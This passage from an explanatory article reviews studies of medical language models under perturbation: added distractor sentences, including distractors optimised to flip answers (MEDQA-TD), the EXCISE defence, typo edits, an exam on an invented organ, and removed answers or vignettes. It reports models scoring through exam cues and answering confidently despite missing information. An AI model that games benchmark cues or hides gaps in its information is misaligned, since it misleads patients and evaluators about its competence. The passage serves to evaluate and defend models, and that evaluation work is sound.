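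Total accuracy hardly changed between runs because wrong answers that became right offset right answers that became wrong. The spurious rate counts only the answers that went from right to wrong. If a model is inconsistent on 13% of questions and has an even chance of being right on each of them, about 3% of all questions will go from right to wrong in a second run even if no sentences are deleted. Qwen-72B's published spurious rate was 2.6% on MMLU and 4.1% on MedXpertQA.

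GPT-4o's answers also vary between runs. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, by having each judge cancer treatments three times at a temperature of 1. All three judgements agreed on 75.6% to 88.8% of cases, depending on the model. If each judgement is a yes or no, any two runs would disagree on about 7% to 16% of cases, with roughly half of the changes in each direction. About 4% to 8% of answers would therefore change from right to wrong. GPT-4o's spurious rates in MedPAIR were between 2.1% and 6.5%, so chance could account for much of them if Hao and colleagues used a similar temperature. A lower temperature would produce less variation.

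Running each full vignette several times would measure this background rate. If GPT-4o changed from right to wrong on 5% of JAMA questions with nothing deleted, the published 6.5% would be little evidence that it relies on irrelevant details. If the rate were only 0.5%, the deletions would account for nearly all of the losses. But random variation can't explain a large net gain, because it adds losses as well as gains.

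Random deletion would show whether the choice of sentences matters. Researchers could remove the same number of words from each vignette without using the relevance labels, and repeat this several times. If accuracy rose as much as it did with the trainees' selection, the labels would have contributed nothing beyond shortening the text. The spurious rate of 6.5% needs the same comparison. If random deletion turned 30% of right answers wrong, the model would depend much more on the sentences the trainees had kept than on those they had removed. If it turned only 7% wrong, the trainees' selection would have preserved little more of the information the model needed than random deletion did.

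Models usually become less accurate when the information to remove is chosen without labels based on the answer. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) removed one category of information at a time, such as demographic details, past history or test results, from MedQA and Medbullets questions. They tested GPT-4o and seven other models, and accuracy fell overall whichever category they removed. On MedQA, the largest drops in accuracy came from removing physical examination findings and test results. On Medbullets, the largest drop came from removing the patient's account of the current illness, followed by demographic details.

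The category closest to MedPAIR's irrelevant sentences was "other information", such as who had come with the patient. Removing it had little effect overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better without it on Medbullets treatment questions, but a gain in such a small group of questions could be due to chance. Lim and colleagues found no general improvement like the 9.6 points MedPAIR reported for GPT-4o on Medbullets. But they removed only one category at a time, which left most of the other background details in place, so removing all such details at once might help more.

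## What happens when irrelevant sentences are added

Deleting a sentence leaves room for argument about how relevant it was. Adding one avoids most of that argument, because its writer can make sure it has nothing to do with the patient. Suppose the case of the man with the swollen knee also contained the sentence "His neighbour's dog once had septic arthritis." The crystals and the sterile cultures are still there, so the answer is still gout, and a model's switch to septic arthritis can't be explained by a missing clue. This test also doesn't require anyone to decide whether the cultures have high or low relevance.

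The added sentence must be irrelevant, such as a remark about a neighbour's dog. A brother with gout would count as family history. Exam candidates learn that questions seldom include irrelevant details, so a model trained on exam questions may treat an odd remark as a hint. Answers also vary between runs, which affects the spurious rate more than total accuracy.

### Jokes and other people's illnesses

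*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025, preprint) introduced MedDistractQA, a benchmark that adds one distractor to each MedQA question. GPT-4o wrote each distractor by taking a medical term from a randomly chosen wrong option and using it in a short sentence with no clinical value. In the figurative set, the term appears in a joke or with another meaning, as when a patient's zodiac sign is Cancer. In the bystander set, it describes the health of someone other than the patient, such as a relative, friend or pet.

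One bystander question is about a 46-year-old man found on the floor outside his apartment. He is drowsy and unsteady, slurs his words and smells of alcohol. His blood alcohol is 0.04%, half the usual US limit for driving and too little to explain his state, so benzodiazepine intoxication (too much of a common type of sedative) fits best. The distractor is that a friend of his aunt carries sweets because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o answered hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) and cited the sweets as support.

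This mistake is a little less absurd than it looks, because the vignette never gives the man's blood sugar, which a doctor would check immediately in any confused patient. The distractor therefore pointed to an option that the text had not ruled out.

In another question, a patient jokes that the plot of a novel is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called the joke a "hint" and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, although it noted that this virus does not usually cause urinary infections. Some of the errors may therefore come from treating the vignette as a puzzle with planted clues, which might do less harm outside exams.

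Vishwanath and colleagues tested 29 models. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Models | Number | Figurative distractors | Bystander distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Open, trained further on medical text | 3 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Open, general | 18 | 10.9 | 10.6 |

Individual models lost between 1.3 and 17.9 points. Models that scored higher on the original questions lost less, and the original score accounted for about half of the variation in losses. This difference would be larger if losses were measured as a share of right answers, because accurate models have more right answers to lose. The proprietary models may have lost less simply because they were more accurate to begin with. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which both reason before answering, were among the most robust.

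Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect on the figurative set, the only one where the researchers tried it. Extra medical training didn't clearly help either, but three models are too few to be sure. Even adding a passage from a standard medical textbook, which software picked for its similarity to the question, changed accuracy by between −10.3 and +1.9 points.

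The proprietary models in the study now have much stronger successors, which should lose less than 3.8 points on the same questions if the trend holds. But GPT-4o chose the wrong options at random, and nobody picked the sentences for their effect, so a small loss on MedDistractQA would not rule out a larger loss on harder distractors.

### Distractors written for a particular wrong option

In October 2026, Hong and colleagues released a harder version of MedQA called MEDQA-TD (MedQA with Targeted Distractors). For each question and distractor type, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote eight candidate sentences per wrong option. It then checked which options each sentence suggested, and the researchers dropped any sentence that suggested the correct one.

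Next, GPT-OSS-120B answered the question with each remaining candidate in place, without reasoning first. The researchers kept the candidate with the highest value of

ln P(wrong option) − ln P(correct option)

using whichever wrong option gave the highest value. Suppose a sentence about a dog with pseudogout leaves gout at 60% and pseudogout at 30%. Its value is ln(0.30 / 0.60) = −0.69. If a sentence about a dog with septic arthritis leaves gout at 35% and septic arthritis at 50%, its value is ln(0.50 / 0.35) = 0.36. The second sentence wins, and because its value is positive, it has changed the answer.

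Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology reviewed 100 of the finished questions. Neither thought that any distractor changed the correct answer. When asked whether a clinician would use the added sentence as evidence, one answered "possibly" for one question and the other for four. Even with no changed answers found in 100 questions, up to about 3% of the whole set could have one, and the reviewers were not practising doctors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used clinicians to validate the red herrings they added to MedQA in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*.

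All nine open-weight models that Hong and colleagues tested lost 19 to 32 points of accuracy on each type of distractor. The table gives the accuracy of six of them, averaged over the two types.

| Model | Original questions | MedDistractQA | MEDQA-TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 54.5% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 77.5% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
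| Phi-4 | 70.9% | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 73.3% | 65.2% | 51.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical, reasoning first) | 74.6% | 65.5% | 55.1% |

Reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy loss on MEDQA-TD from about 30 points to 20. The models tested were small, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy the best models of 2026 would lose.

The losses are also high by design. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the researchers compared the final distractors with random ones from the same pool. Picking the most vulnerable wrong option lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.1 points, and picking the most effective wording lowered it by about as much again. Selection therefore accounts for roughly 7 to 12 points of each model's loss. The distractors also come just before the question, and every model scored 4.1 to 10.5 points higher when the same sentence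 came at the start or in the middle.

Distractors mostly changed answers when the model's choice was already close. The researchers took the questions that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had first answered correctly and grouped them by the gap between the score of the correct option and that of the option the distractor targeted. In the quarter of questions with the smallest gap, 57% to 78% of answers switched to the target, compared with 10% to 25% in the quarter with the largest gap, which is still a lot for an irrelevant sentence. This pattern probably helps explain why more accurate models lose less accuracy, since they should have fewer close choices.

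Distractors draw the model toward an option largely because they are associated with it. The most effective ones raised their target's score even when the model saw only the question and the options, without any patient description. Remarks borrowed from other questions, which shared no important words with the options, had much less influence. Adding up to three of these remarks raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 points because they diluted the distractor's effect. Background details such as the school bus may therefore do little harm unless they resemble one of the options. This would fit Lim and colleagues' finding that removing miscellaneous background had little effect overall.

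Irrelevant sentences can also raise accuracy. When Hong and colleagues added sentences that pointed to the correct option, accuracy across four models rose from about 65% to 78.5%, although the sentences gave no new information about the patient. On a benchmark, this gain would look like medical skill.

### How EXCISE removes a distractor

Hong and colleagues also developed EXCISE, a method that tries to find the distractor and cancel its effect while the model is answering. It blocks the model's attention to one sentence, so the sentence stays in the text but the model can't use it when processing what follows.

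The method has five steps:

1. Give the model the whole question and record its score for each option. Call the two highest scores ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. The margin is *m* = ℓ₁ − ℓ₂.
2. Block one sentence at a time and record the new scores of the same two options. The influence of sentence *i* is *aᵢ* = *m* − (ℓ₁⁽ⁱ⁾ − ℓ₂⁽ⁱ⁾), where the superscript marks the scores with sentence *i* blocked.
3. Select the sentence with the highest *aᵢ*, which is the one that most supports the current answer.
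4. Measure how badly that sentence fits the rest of the case, using the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally for each word).
5. If the misfit is above a threshold, keep the sentence blocked and use the answer the model gives without it. Otherwise keep the original answer.

Suppose the sentence about the neighbour's dog has pushed a model from gout to septic arthritis. The scores below are invented.

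| Blocked sentence | Septic arthritis | Gout | Difference | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | |
| The neighbour's dog | 0.8 | 2.3 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| The fever | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| The crystals | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | −1.7 |

The dog has the most influence, so EXCISE checks how well it fits. The model reads the sentence alone and then the rest of the case alone, and EXCISE averages the hidden states of each. It removes a component that all sentences share, then calculates the cosine similarity *c* between the two averages, which is higher when they are more alike. The misfit, which the researchers call discordance, compares this similarity with those of the other sentences:

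*dᵢ* = −(*cᵢ* − mean of the others) / (standard deviation of the others)

If the sentence about the dog has a similarity of 0.05, and the other sentences average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its misfit is (0.45 − 0.05) / 0.2 = 2. This is above the threshold of 1 used for two of the three models in the main test, so EXCISE would keep the sentence blocked and the answer would return to gout.

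The second check matters most when there is no distractor. In the original case, the crystals probably have the most influence, and blocking them would remove the best evidence. EXCISE does not block them because they fit the rest of the case. When Hong and colleagues turned off this check, accuracy on the original questions fell by 8 to 10 points.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for EXCISE and three rival methods.

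| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-Meerkat-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Steering the model's internal states | +4.7 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| Having the model rewrite the case first | +2.8 | +15.0 | +8.1 |
| EXCISE | +22.8 | +16.7 | +21.4 |
| EXCISE on questions without a distractor | −1.6 | −2.1 | −1.5 |

Rewriting worked only when the model left out the distractor; otherwise, the gain was at most 0.9 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting did slightly better than EXCISE on MedDistractQA, where the distractors were weaker.

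Letting the models reason before answering raised their accuracy on MEDQA-TD by 7 to 11 points, and adding EXCISE raised it by another 13.5 to 17.3 points. A rival method, which had the models identify irrelevant details before reasoning, led to slightly to moderately lower accuracy than reasoning alone.

Another approach turns off the attention heads (small units within the attention mechanism) that earlier research had linked to distraction. This raised average accuracy on MEDQA-TD from 40.8% to 58.8%. But when the added sentence pointed to the correct option, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 32.9%, because the models were avoiding whatever option the sentence pointed to instead of ignoring the sentence. Blocking the added sentence gave about 65% in both situations, close to the accuracy without any added sentence.

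EXCISE could reduce accuracy on ordinary questions more for better models. On the original MedQA questions, it corrected 4.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and changed 6.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. At the same rates, a model with 97% accuracy would lose about 6 percentage points, because it has few wrong answers to correct. The rates may well be lower for stronger models. EXCISE also requires access to a model's internal workings, so an outside researcher can't apply it to a commercial model, and it only works for questions with answer options.

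Newer models may respond better to instructions. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz, 2025), six models current in December 2025 read two short epilepsy cases. Each case had two versions, one about a well-off man and one about a poor, unkempt woman. In the first case, where the researchers counted epilepsy as the correct diagnosis, the models gave it 58% of the time for the man and 13% for the woman. When the models were told to imagine the case without its irrelevant facts, these figures rose to 68% and 42%.

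The average does not show how much the models differed. With the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy for the woman rose from 0% to 100%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 30% to 0%. Two cases are very few, even with ten runs of each. One supposedly irrelevant detail, that the woman came from Mexico, was also arguably relevant, because a parasitic brain infection is a known cause of seizures there. Her normal brain scan makes that infection unlikely, but a doctor might still consider it.

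### When the model represents the sentence as out of place

When a distractor turns a right answer wrong, it is usually the sentence that fits the case worst, as measured in the models' hidden states. On unchanged questions, the sentence that most influenced the answer was the worst-fitting one only 12% to 13% of the time, slightly less than chance.

Many of the errors occur because the model fails to use information it already has. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, called the aunt's parrot a red herring but still based its answer on it. More medical knowledge would not necessarily fix this, which may partly explain why extra medical training didn't help much.

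Hong and colleagues had to extract the signal with their own calculation, and in most models it appeared only after they removed the shared component. The result does not show that a model uses this signal when it answers, so it would be too strong to say that the models know the sentence is irrelevant.

A sentence can fit poorly with the rest of a vignette and still be relevant to the diagnosis. For example, a pet parrot is a classic clue to psittacosis, a lung infection that people catch from birds, but in a case full of coughs and fevers, the sentence about the bird might fit worst. EXCISE could then block the best clue in the vignette, which may explain some of the cases where it turned a right answer into a wrong one. EXCISE also sometimes fails to block irrelevant sentences. It missed more bystander distractors than figurative ones, possibly because another person's illness sounds more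 like part of the case than a joke does.

The signal is clearer in some models than in others. MedGemma-27B lost about as much accuracy as the others, but the distractor was its worst-fitting sentence in only 2% to 17% of questions. MedGemma may represent the mismatch in a way this measure misses, or may not represent it at all.

### Changes to the way a patient writes

Real patients make typing errors, hesitate and exaggerate. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) changed patient messages in nine ways. It swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hesitant or colourful language, inserted exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, and put whole messages into lower or upper case. The messages came from 61 cancer cases and 147 posts on a Reddit forum, none of them about conditions specific to one sex.

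Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, replied to each message. The researchers recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or other resource. They also ran the original messages several times and subtracted the changes that occurred by chance:

extra changes = (share of advice that differs after the edit) − (share that differs when the original runs again)

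MedPAIR's spurious rate lacks this correction. Where it was applied, advice about managing at home still changed 5.4 to 12.9 percentage points more often than expected. Colourful language, with words such as "wow" and "really", had the largest effect. It also caused a 5.9-point rise in how often models told patients to stay at home when clinicians thought they needed care.

Total accuracy on these messages did not change, so improvements on other messages must have offset the new mistakes. For a patient, wrongly staying at home is usually worse than an unnecessary appointment, but an accuracy score counts each as one error.

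Some of the edits are not entirely neutral, since a patient who "sort of" has chest pain gives a doctor less information than one who has it. Llama-3-8B, a small model, wrote the hesitant and colourful versions and may have altered a few clinical details. Extra spaces are a cleaner test, and they still changed the advice about managing at home by 6.4 points more than chance.

The same researchers edited 1,333 exam and dermatology cases and had the models name the diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every kind of edit, whether the model read a vignette, a conversation or a summary. Oddly, capital letters, typos and a change of gender all lowered accuracy by similar amounts. Some other difference between the original and edited runs may have contributed, so these drops are weaker evidence than the changes in advice.

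A related study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), did include people: 36 medical students and four models gave the same three kinds of advice on 800 texts. The researchers concluded that changes to gender and style affected the models more than the students, while conversations and summaries written by AI affected the students more. Summaries can leave out findings, so the students may have been right to change their advice.

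The first conclusion is shaky because of how the researchers measured stability. They used mutual information, which measures how well the advice on the original text predicts the advice on the edited one:

MI = Σ P(*a*, *b*) ln [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

Here *a* is the advice before the edit and *b* is the advice after it. A model that always advises against managing at home scores 0, even though its advice never changes. People who say yes half the time and change their answer on a tenth of the cases score 0.37. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home, so they would have scored low on that question however stable their advice was.

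### Whether doctors filter out such details

Vishwanath and colleagues write that language models lack the human clinician's "intrinsic ability" to filter irrelevant information, but their study did not test clinicians. Experiments with doctors in the Netherlands suggest that this ability is far from reliable.

In *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* (2012), Mamede, Splinter and colleagues studied details that suggest a disease the patient doesn't have. In one example, a patient with an overactive thyroid and weak muscles takes a statin, a cholesterol drug that can also cause muscle problems. The statin draws attention and suggests the wrong diagnosis.

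The researchers reanalysed diagnoses by 34 hospital residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, and 50 medical students. The cases all came from real patients, and each participant diagnosed four of them quickly. For four others, they listed the findings for and against their first diagnosis, then did the same for the alternatives. Five experienced specialists identified the distracting details and the mistakes each could cause.

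| Residents' diagnoses | Quick | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43% | 52% |
| Plausible but incorrect | 18% | 21% |
| Wrong because of a distracting detail | 21% | 12% |
| Wrong for another reason | 18% | 15% |

Reflection nearly halved the residents' errors from distracting details but did not help the students. Mamede and colleagues suggest that, to benefit from reflection, people need to know enough to recognise which findings separate one disease from another. Reasoning also helped Qwen3-8B with the distractors it was given, although the model's reasoning and the residents' reflection may have little in common.

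The specialists linked the errors to the details afterwards, and there was no version of each case without those details for comparison, so some residents might have made the same mistakes anyway. Mamede and other colleagues added that comparison in a later experiment, *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014). They gave 72 residents 12 cases, half simple and half complex. Each case had three versions: without a distracting detail, with one near the beginning, or with one near the end. Each resident saw four cases in each version.

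On the complex cases, the residents were right 43% of the time without the detail and only 18% of the time when it came early. That 25-point loss is as large as many of the losses on MEDQA-TD. When the detail came late, they were right 36% of the time, which was not significantly lower than 43%. The early detail may have led the residents to settle on a diagnosis before they reached the better evidence. By contrast, the small models in Hong and colleagues' tests lost the most accuracy when the distractor came last.

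However, the two kinds of distraction differ. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) describes one of the altered cases from the 2014 experiment. The patient has stomach cancer, but also smokes, takes painkillers that can damage the stomach, and has a father who had a stomach ulcer. These details make an ulcer more likely, so a careful doctor should give them some weight, even though the other findings outweigh them. The experiments show that doctors can give too much weight to misleading evidence, which is a more understandable mistake than giving any weight to an irrelevant detail such as an aunt's parrot.

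Schmidt and colleagues gave the same vignettes to GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The table combines the simple and complex cases.

| Version of the case | Residents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No distracting detail | 54% | 58% |
| Detail at the beginning | 39% | 25% |
| Detail at the end | 44% | 34% |

GPT-4 lost more accuracy than the residents did, but its scores amount to about seven, three and four correct answers out of 12. The difference from the residents was not statistically significant, though with so few cases, that doesn't show that they were equally easy to mislead.

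Two other experiments came closer to testing an irrelevant detail. They described the same patients either as neutral or as disruptive, for example aggressive or distrustful. When the patient was disruptive, the residents' accuracy fell from 64% to 54% in one experiment and from 51% to 41% in the other. GPT-4's fell from 67% to 50% and from 63% to 50%, though each drop may reflect only one case. Aggression can be a symptom, but Schmidt and colleagues say that the descriptions did not hint at a particular disease.

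A distraction from outside the case lowered the residents' accuracy but not GPT-4's. In one experiment, they first judged a diagnosis for another patient, then saw patients with similar symptoms but different diseases. Their accuracy was 39% on these cases, compared with 55% on cases that did not resemble the earlier patient. GPT-4 scored 75% on both. In a similar experiment, participants first read a Wikipedia article about a disease. The residents' accuracy in diagnosing similar diseases fell from 70% to 56%, while GPT-4's stayed at 50%.

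## Correct answers that do not depend on the patient's findings

A model can give a correct answer that hardly depends on the patient's findings. This problem is harder to notice than when an added sentence makes a model change a right answer to a wrong one.

A model could do this in several ways in the case of the man with the swollen knee. Exam writers often build a wrong option by altering the right one, so a list with both gout and pseudogout suggests that one of them is correct, even to a reader who doesn't know either word. The model's training data may also have included hundreds of questions in which a middle-aged man who drinks wakes up with a hot joint, nearly all with the answer gout. Or the data may have included this exact question, and the model may reproduce the answer.

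### An organ that does not exist

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can score through exam technique alone. They created an exam about the Glianorex, an organ they had made up. A physician drafted a short description of its anatomy, hormones, diseases and tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the description into a textbook of about 35,000 words, and between them wrote 488 four-option questions from the textbooks. The models taking the exam never saw the textbooks.

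The models still chose the correct option 63.8% of the time, averaged over the English and French versions. Two physicians, who had not seen the textbooks either, answered 100 of the English questions and scored 27% each, about what guessing would give. If a model works out some answers and guesses the rest from four options, a score of 63.8% means it worked out about half.

The researchers then hid the questions from one model, DeepSeek-V3, and showed it only the options. Its accuracy fell from 70.1% to 46.5%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. The options alone therefore raised accuracy 21.5 points above chance, and the wording of the questions added another 23.6. The options DeepSeek-V3 chose were no longer or shorter than the rest, so length was not the clue.

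Some of its written reasoning was explicitly about exams. It preferred a highly specific option when the others were generic, and it picked one option because that option "stands out as the most 'constructed' correct answer". In other cases it applied what is true of real autoimmune diseases to the invented one. That is partly legitimate, because a doctor faced with an unknown inflammatory disease would also reason from known ones. But the physicians had the same general knowledge and it didn't help them, so it probably doesn't explain most of the models' score. The physicians may also have tried less hard on an exam full of nonsense words, and they told the researchers they had resorted to guessing.

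A bigger weakness is that language models wrote the questions. The correct option came from a textbook passage, but the models had to invent the wrong ones, which may have left traces that another language model can detect. The two physicians rated the quality of the questions at about 6.9 out of 7, so any such traces were not obvious to people. Professional exam writers try to remove such clues, so the options in real exams probably contain fewer of them.

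Training on exam questions seems to strengthen the effect. Two small models with extra medical training, one of which had trained only on multiple-choice questions, beat the model they were built from on the English version but not on the French one. In the tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, the two medical models also lost the most accuracy when the answer options were removed, 40.0 and 37.6 points compared with an average of 31.3, but on Medbullets alone two general models lost more.

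Exam technique alone could not produce today's scores, even if it worked as well on real questions as on the exam about an invented organ. A model that knew 92% of the MedQA answers and got 63.8% of the rest through technique would score 97%. If it guessed blindly on the rest, it would need to know 96% to get the same score. Technique could therefore add only a few points to a current model's score. But "knowing" an answer here includes recognising a familiar pattern or remembering the question, and the invented-organ exam can't test for either.

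### Questions the model may have seen

Nananukul and Kejriwal had models reconstruct questions from the answer options alone. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reconstruction matched the original question. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the highest success rate, at 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest model had 9.3%.

A model can match the original question by guessing it from the answer options, without having memorised it. Given the options gout, pseudogout, septic arthritis and rheumatoid arthritis, most medical students would write a question about a hot, swollen joint. More accurate models reconstructed more questions, but they may have memorised more or may be better at guessing a question from its options.

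The models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the others, and this gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without options. Some of the gap probably exists because easier questions are also easier to reconstruct. Depending on the model, only 7% to 25% of all questions were both reconstructed and answered correctly, while 56% to 71% were answered correctly without being reconstructed. The larger model from each company also had an advantage on questions that the company's smaller model got wrong. It reconstructed those questions less often than usual, which is further evidence against memorisation as the main explanation.

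MedQA comes with 10,178 training questions drawn from the same exams as the test questions, and many of them present the same diseases in the same textbook form. A model could learn from these that a certain kind of patient goes with a certain answer without remembering any single question, and the reconstruction test would not detect this.

If models mainly recalled facts and patterns, they might do worse on questions built around a patient. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap on a Chinese exam in prenatal ultrasound. ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4 got 90% to 95% of the factual questions right but only 60% to 70% of the vignettes. A senior physician scored 95% on the vignettes, but a less senior one scored 65%, and there were only 20 vignettes. The same models scored 89% to 96% on 47 questions that followed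 a case as new information arrived, so they were not weak on cases in general.

### Replacing the correct option

Recognizing a familiar pattern should help less when the familiar answer is missing. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Six models answered both versions of these questions after reasoning step by step.

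| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The article's text and table assign the three middle drops to different models, so it is uncertain which of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o lost the most. The limits of the published confidence intervals also all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 74, not 68, which suggests that the researchers calculated them on an earlier set of questions. Neither error changes the overall finding that the two models trained to reason before answering lost much less than the other four.

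A model that reasons through the medicine could still do worse on the changed version, so Bedi and colleagues are too strict in arguing that it should do equally well on both because the clinical reasoning is unchanged. In the original knee question, a model only has to find gout more convincing than the other options, whereas in the changed version it has to reject pseudogout, septic arthritis and rheumatoid arthritis one by one. If it correctly rejects each wrong option with probability *r*, and its mistakes are independent, it will choose "None of the other answers" with probability *r*³, which is only 73% when *r* is 90%. DeepSeek-R1's 83.8% corresponds to about 94% per option, and Llama's 42.6% to about 75%.

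People would find the changed questions harder for the same reason. US licensing exams also avoid "none of the above" options, so an experienced candidate might distrust one. Bedi and colleagues did not give either version to doctors or students, so it is unknown how much of the drop is specific to language models.

Correct answers to the changed questions are also ambiguous. A student who expects gout without having used the crystals will look for it among the options, not find it, and may correctly choose "None of the other answers". The test is better at detecting a model that chooses the nearest familiar option than at showing which findings led to the diagnosis.

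Newer models lose much less. In July 2026, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) repeated the test with four models on the first 100 questions of the MedQA test set.

| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 82% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 88% | 6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 94% | 2 |

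On a larger set of 300 questions, the models missed the replaced answer 7.7% to 15.7% of the time. Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so the models were not relying on the position of the correct answer.

Part of the improvement comes from the prompt. Afrasyab told the models that one option might say the answer was not listed, and that they should choose it if it fitted best. Bedi and colleagues gave their models no such hint. But Afrasyab's test was harder in another way, because he used the questions in order without a clinician's check, which had led Bedi and colleagues to drop 32 of their 100 questions. Many exam questions ask for the best next step, and once that step is removed, the second best may be a reasonable choice. If a third of Afrasyab's 300 questions had this flaw, about 100 would be affected, and the models missed only 23 to 47, so most of their remaining errors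 could be defensible answers. The weakness persists on short factual questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, where the same models missed the replaced answer 25% to 41% of the time.

### Withholding the vignette

Afrasyab also tested more directly whether models need the patient's findings by deleting the vignette from each MedQA question and leaving the final question and the options. He added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question" and counted it as the only correct one. On 300 questions, Grok 4.3 chose one of the medical options 8.7% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 12.7%, GPT-5.5 17.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 22.3%.

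These percentages include cases in which the model picked the original correct answer, and some of those answers were probably sound. An exam question may end by asking which drug blocks a named enzyme, which a reader can answer without knowing anything about the patient. MedMCQA questions are short and usually complete in themselves, and all four models answered 86% to 92% of them after the supposed context was removed. Afrasyab treats that result as a fault in the test, not in the models.

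*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks, mostly with images, and found that they often chose the right answer after the images were removed. The remaining text may be enough, as it is in the knee case without the crystals.

If a model answers correctly without the vignette, the question can be answered without the findings, but the model may still use them when they are present. The table gives invented probabilities that two models, C and D, answer "gout".

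| What the model reads | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| The question and options only | 60% | 60% |
| The full vignette | 98% | 62% |
| The vignette with the crystals of pseudogout | 3% | 61% |

Both models answer gout with and without the vignette, so withholding it doesn't distinguish them. Model C starts with a reasonable guess and revises it to fit the evidence, while Model D keeps its guess whatever the fluid contains. The difference appears only when someone changes a finding so that the guess becomes wrong, or removes single findings and measures how the probabilities change.

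The same limit applies to the exam about the Glianorex. DeepSeek-V3 answered 70.1% of the questions correctly when it saw them in full and 46.5% when it saw only the options, so at least 23.6% of its answers must have been right only because it had read the question. It got between 16.6% and 46.5% of the questions right both ways, and reading the full question may have contributed to those answers too.

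Real patients usually leave out some information rather than all of it, and a careful doctor notices. To imitate this, Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checked whether the model acknowledged the gap or answered as if nothing were missing. When models from other companies did the grading, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a confident answer in 8% of conversations, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%. Gemini had been the best at detecting a replaced answer, so that skill may not carry over to detecting missing information.

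The grading could be too lenient or too strict. On a sample of 50 replies, the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52% as suitably cautious, while the four grading models accepted 66% to 84%. But some of the shortened messages did not need a cautious reply. Of 33 that Afrasyab examined himself, 14 could still be answered, and 7 were requests for writing or administrative help.

### Grading the reasoning against an expert's

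Researchers can also leave the question unchanged and check whether a model's explanation contains the steps an expert would take. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions from ten existing datasets. Ten medical experts wrote out the reasoning for each question step by step. A second language model compares the explanation with the expert's steps, and the score is the share of those steps that the explanation covers.

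This method depends on the expert's steps. With them, the automatic scores correlated well with those of human experts (0.68 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match). Without them, the correlation was 0.27 at best, and all twelve models averaged between 82% and 91%. A grading model given only the explanation apparently accepts almost anything that reads well. Small grading models also scored too high, even when given the expert's steps.

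MedGemma-27B, a fairly small medical model from Google, ranked first for its written reasoning with 76.9%, ahead of OpenAI's much larger o3. On MedQA, the order would probably be reversed. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 92.0% for MedGemma-27B, while o1, the predecessor of o3, leads the Vals AI leaderboard with 96.5%. These scores come from different questions, but they suggest that models with better written reasoning are not consistently more accurate. Zhou and colleagues also describe a case in which flawed reasoning led to a correct answer.

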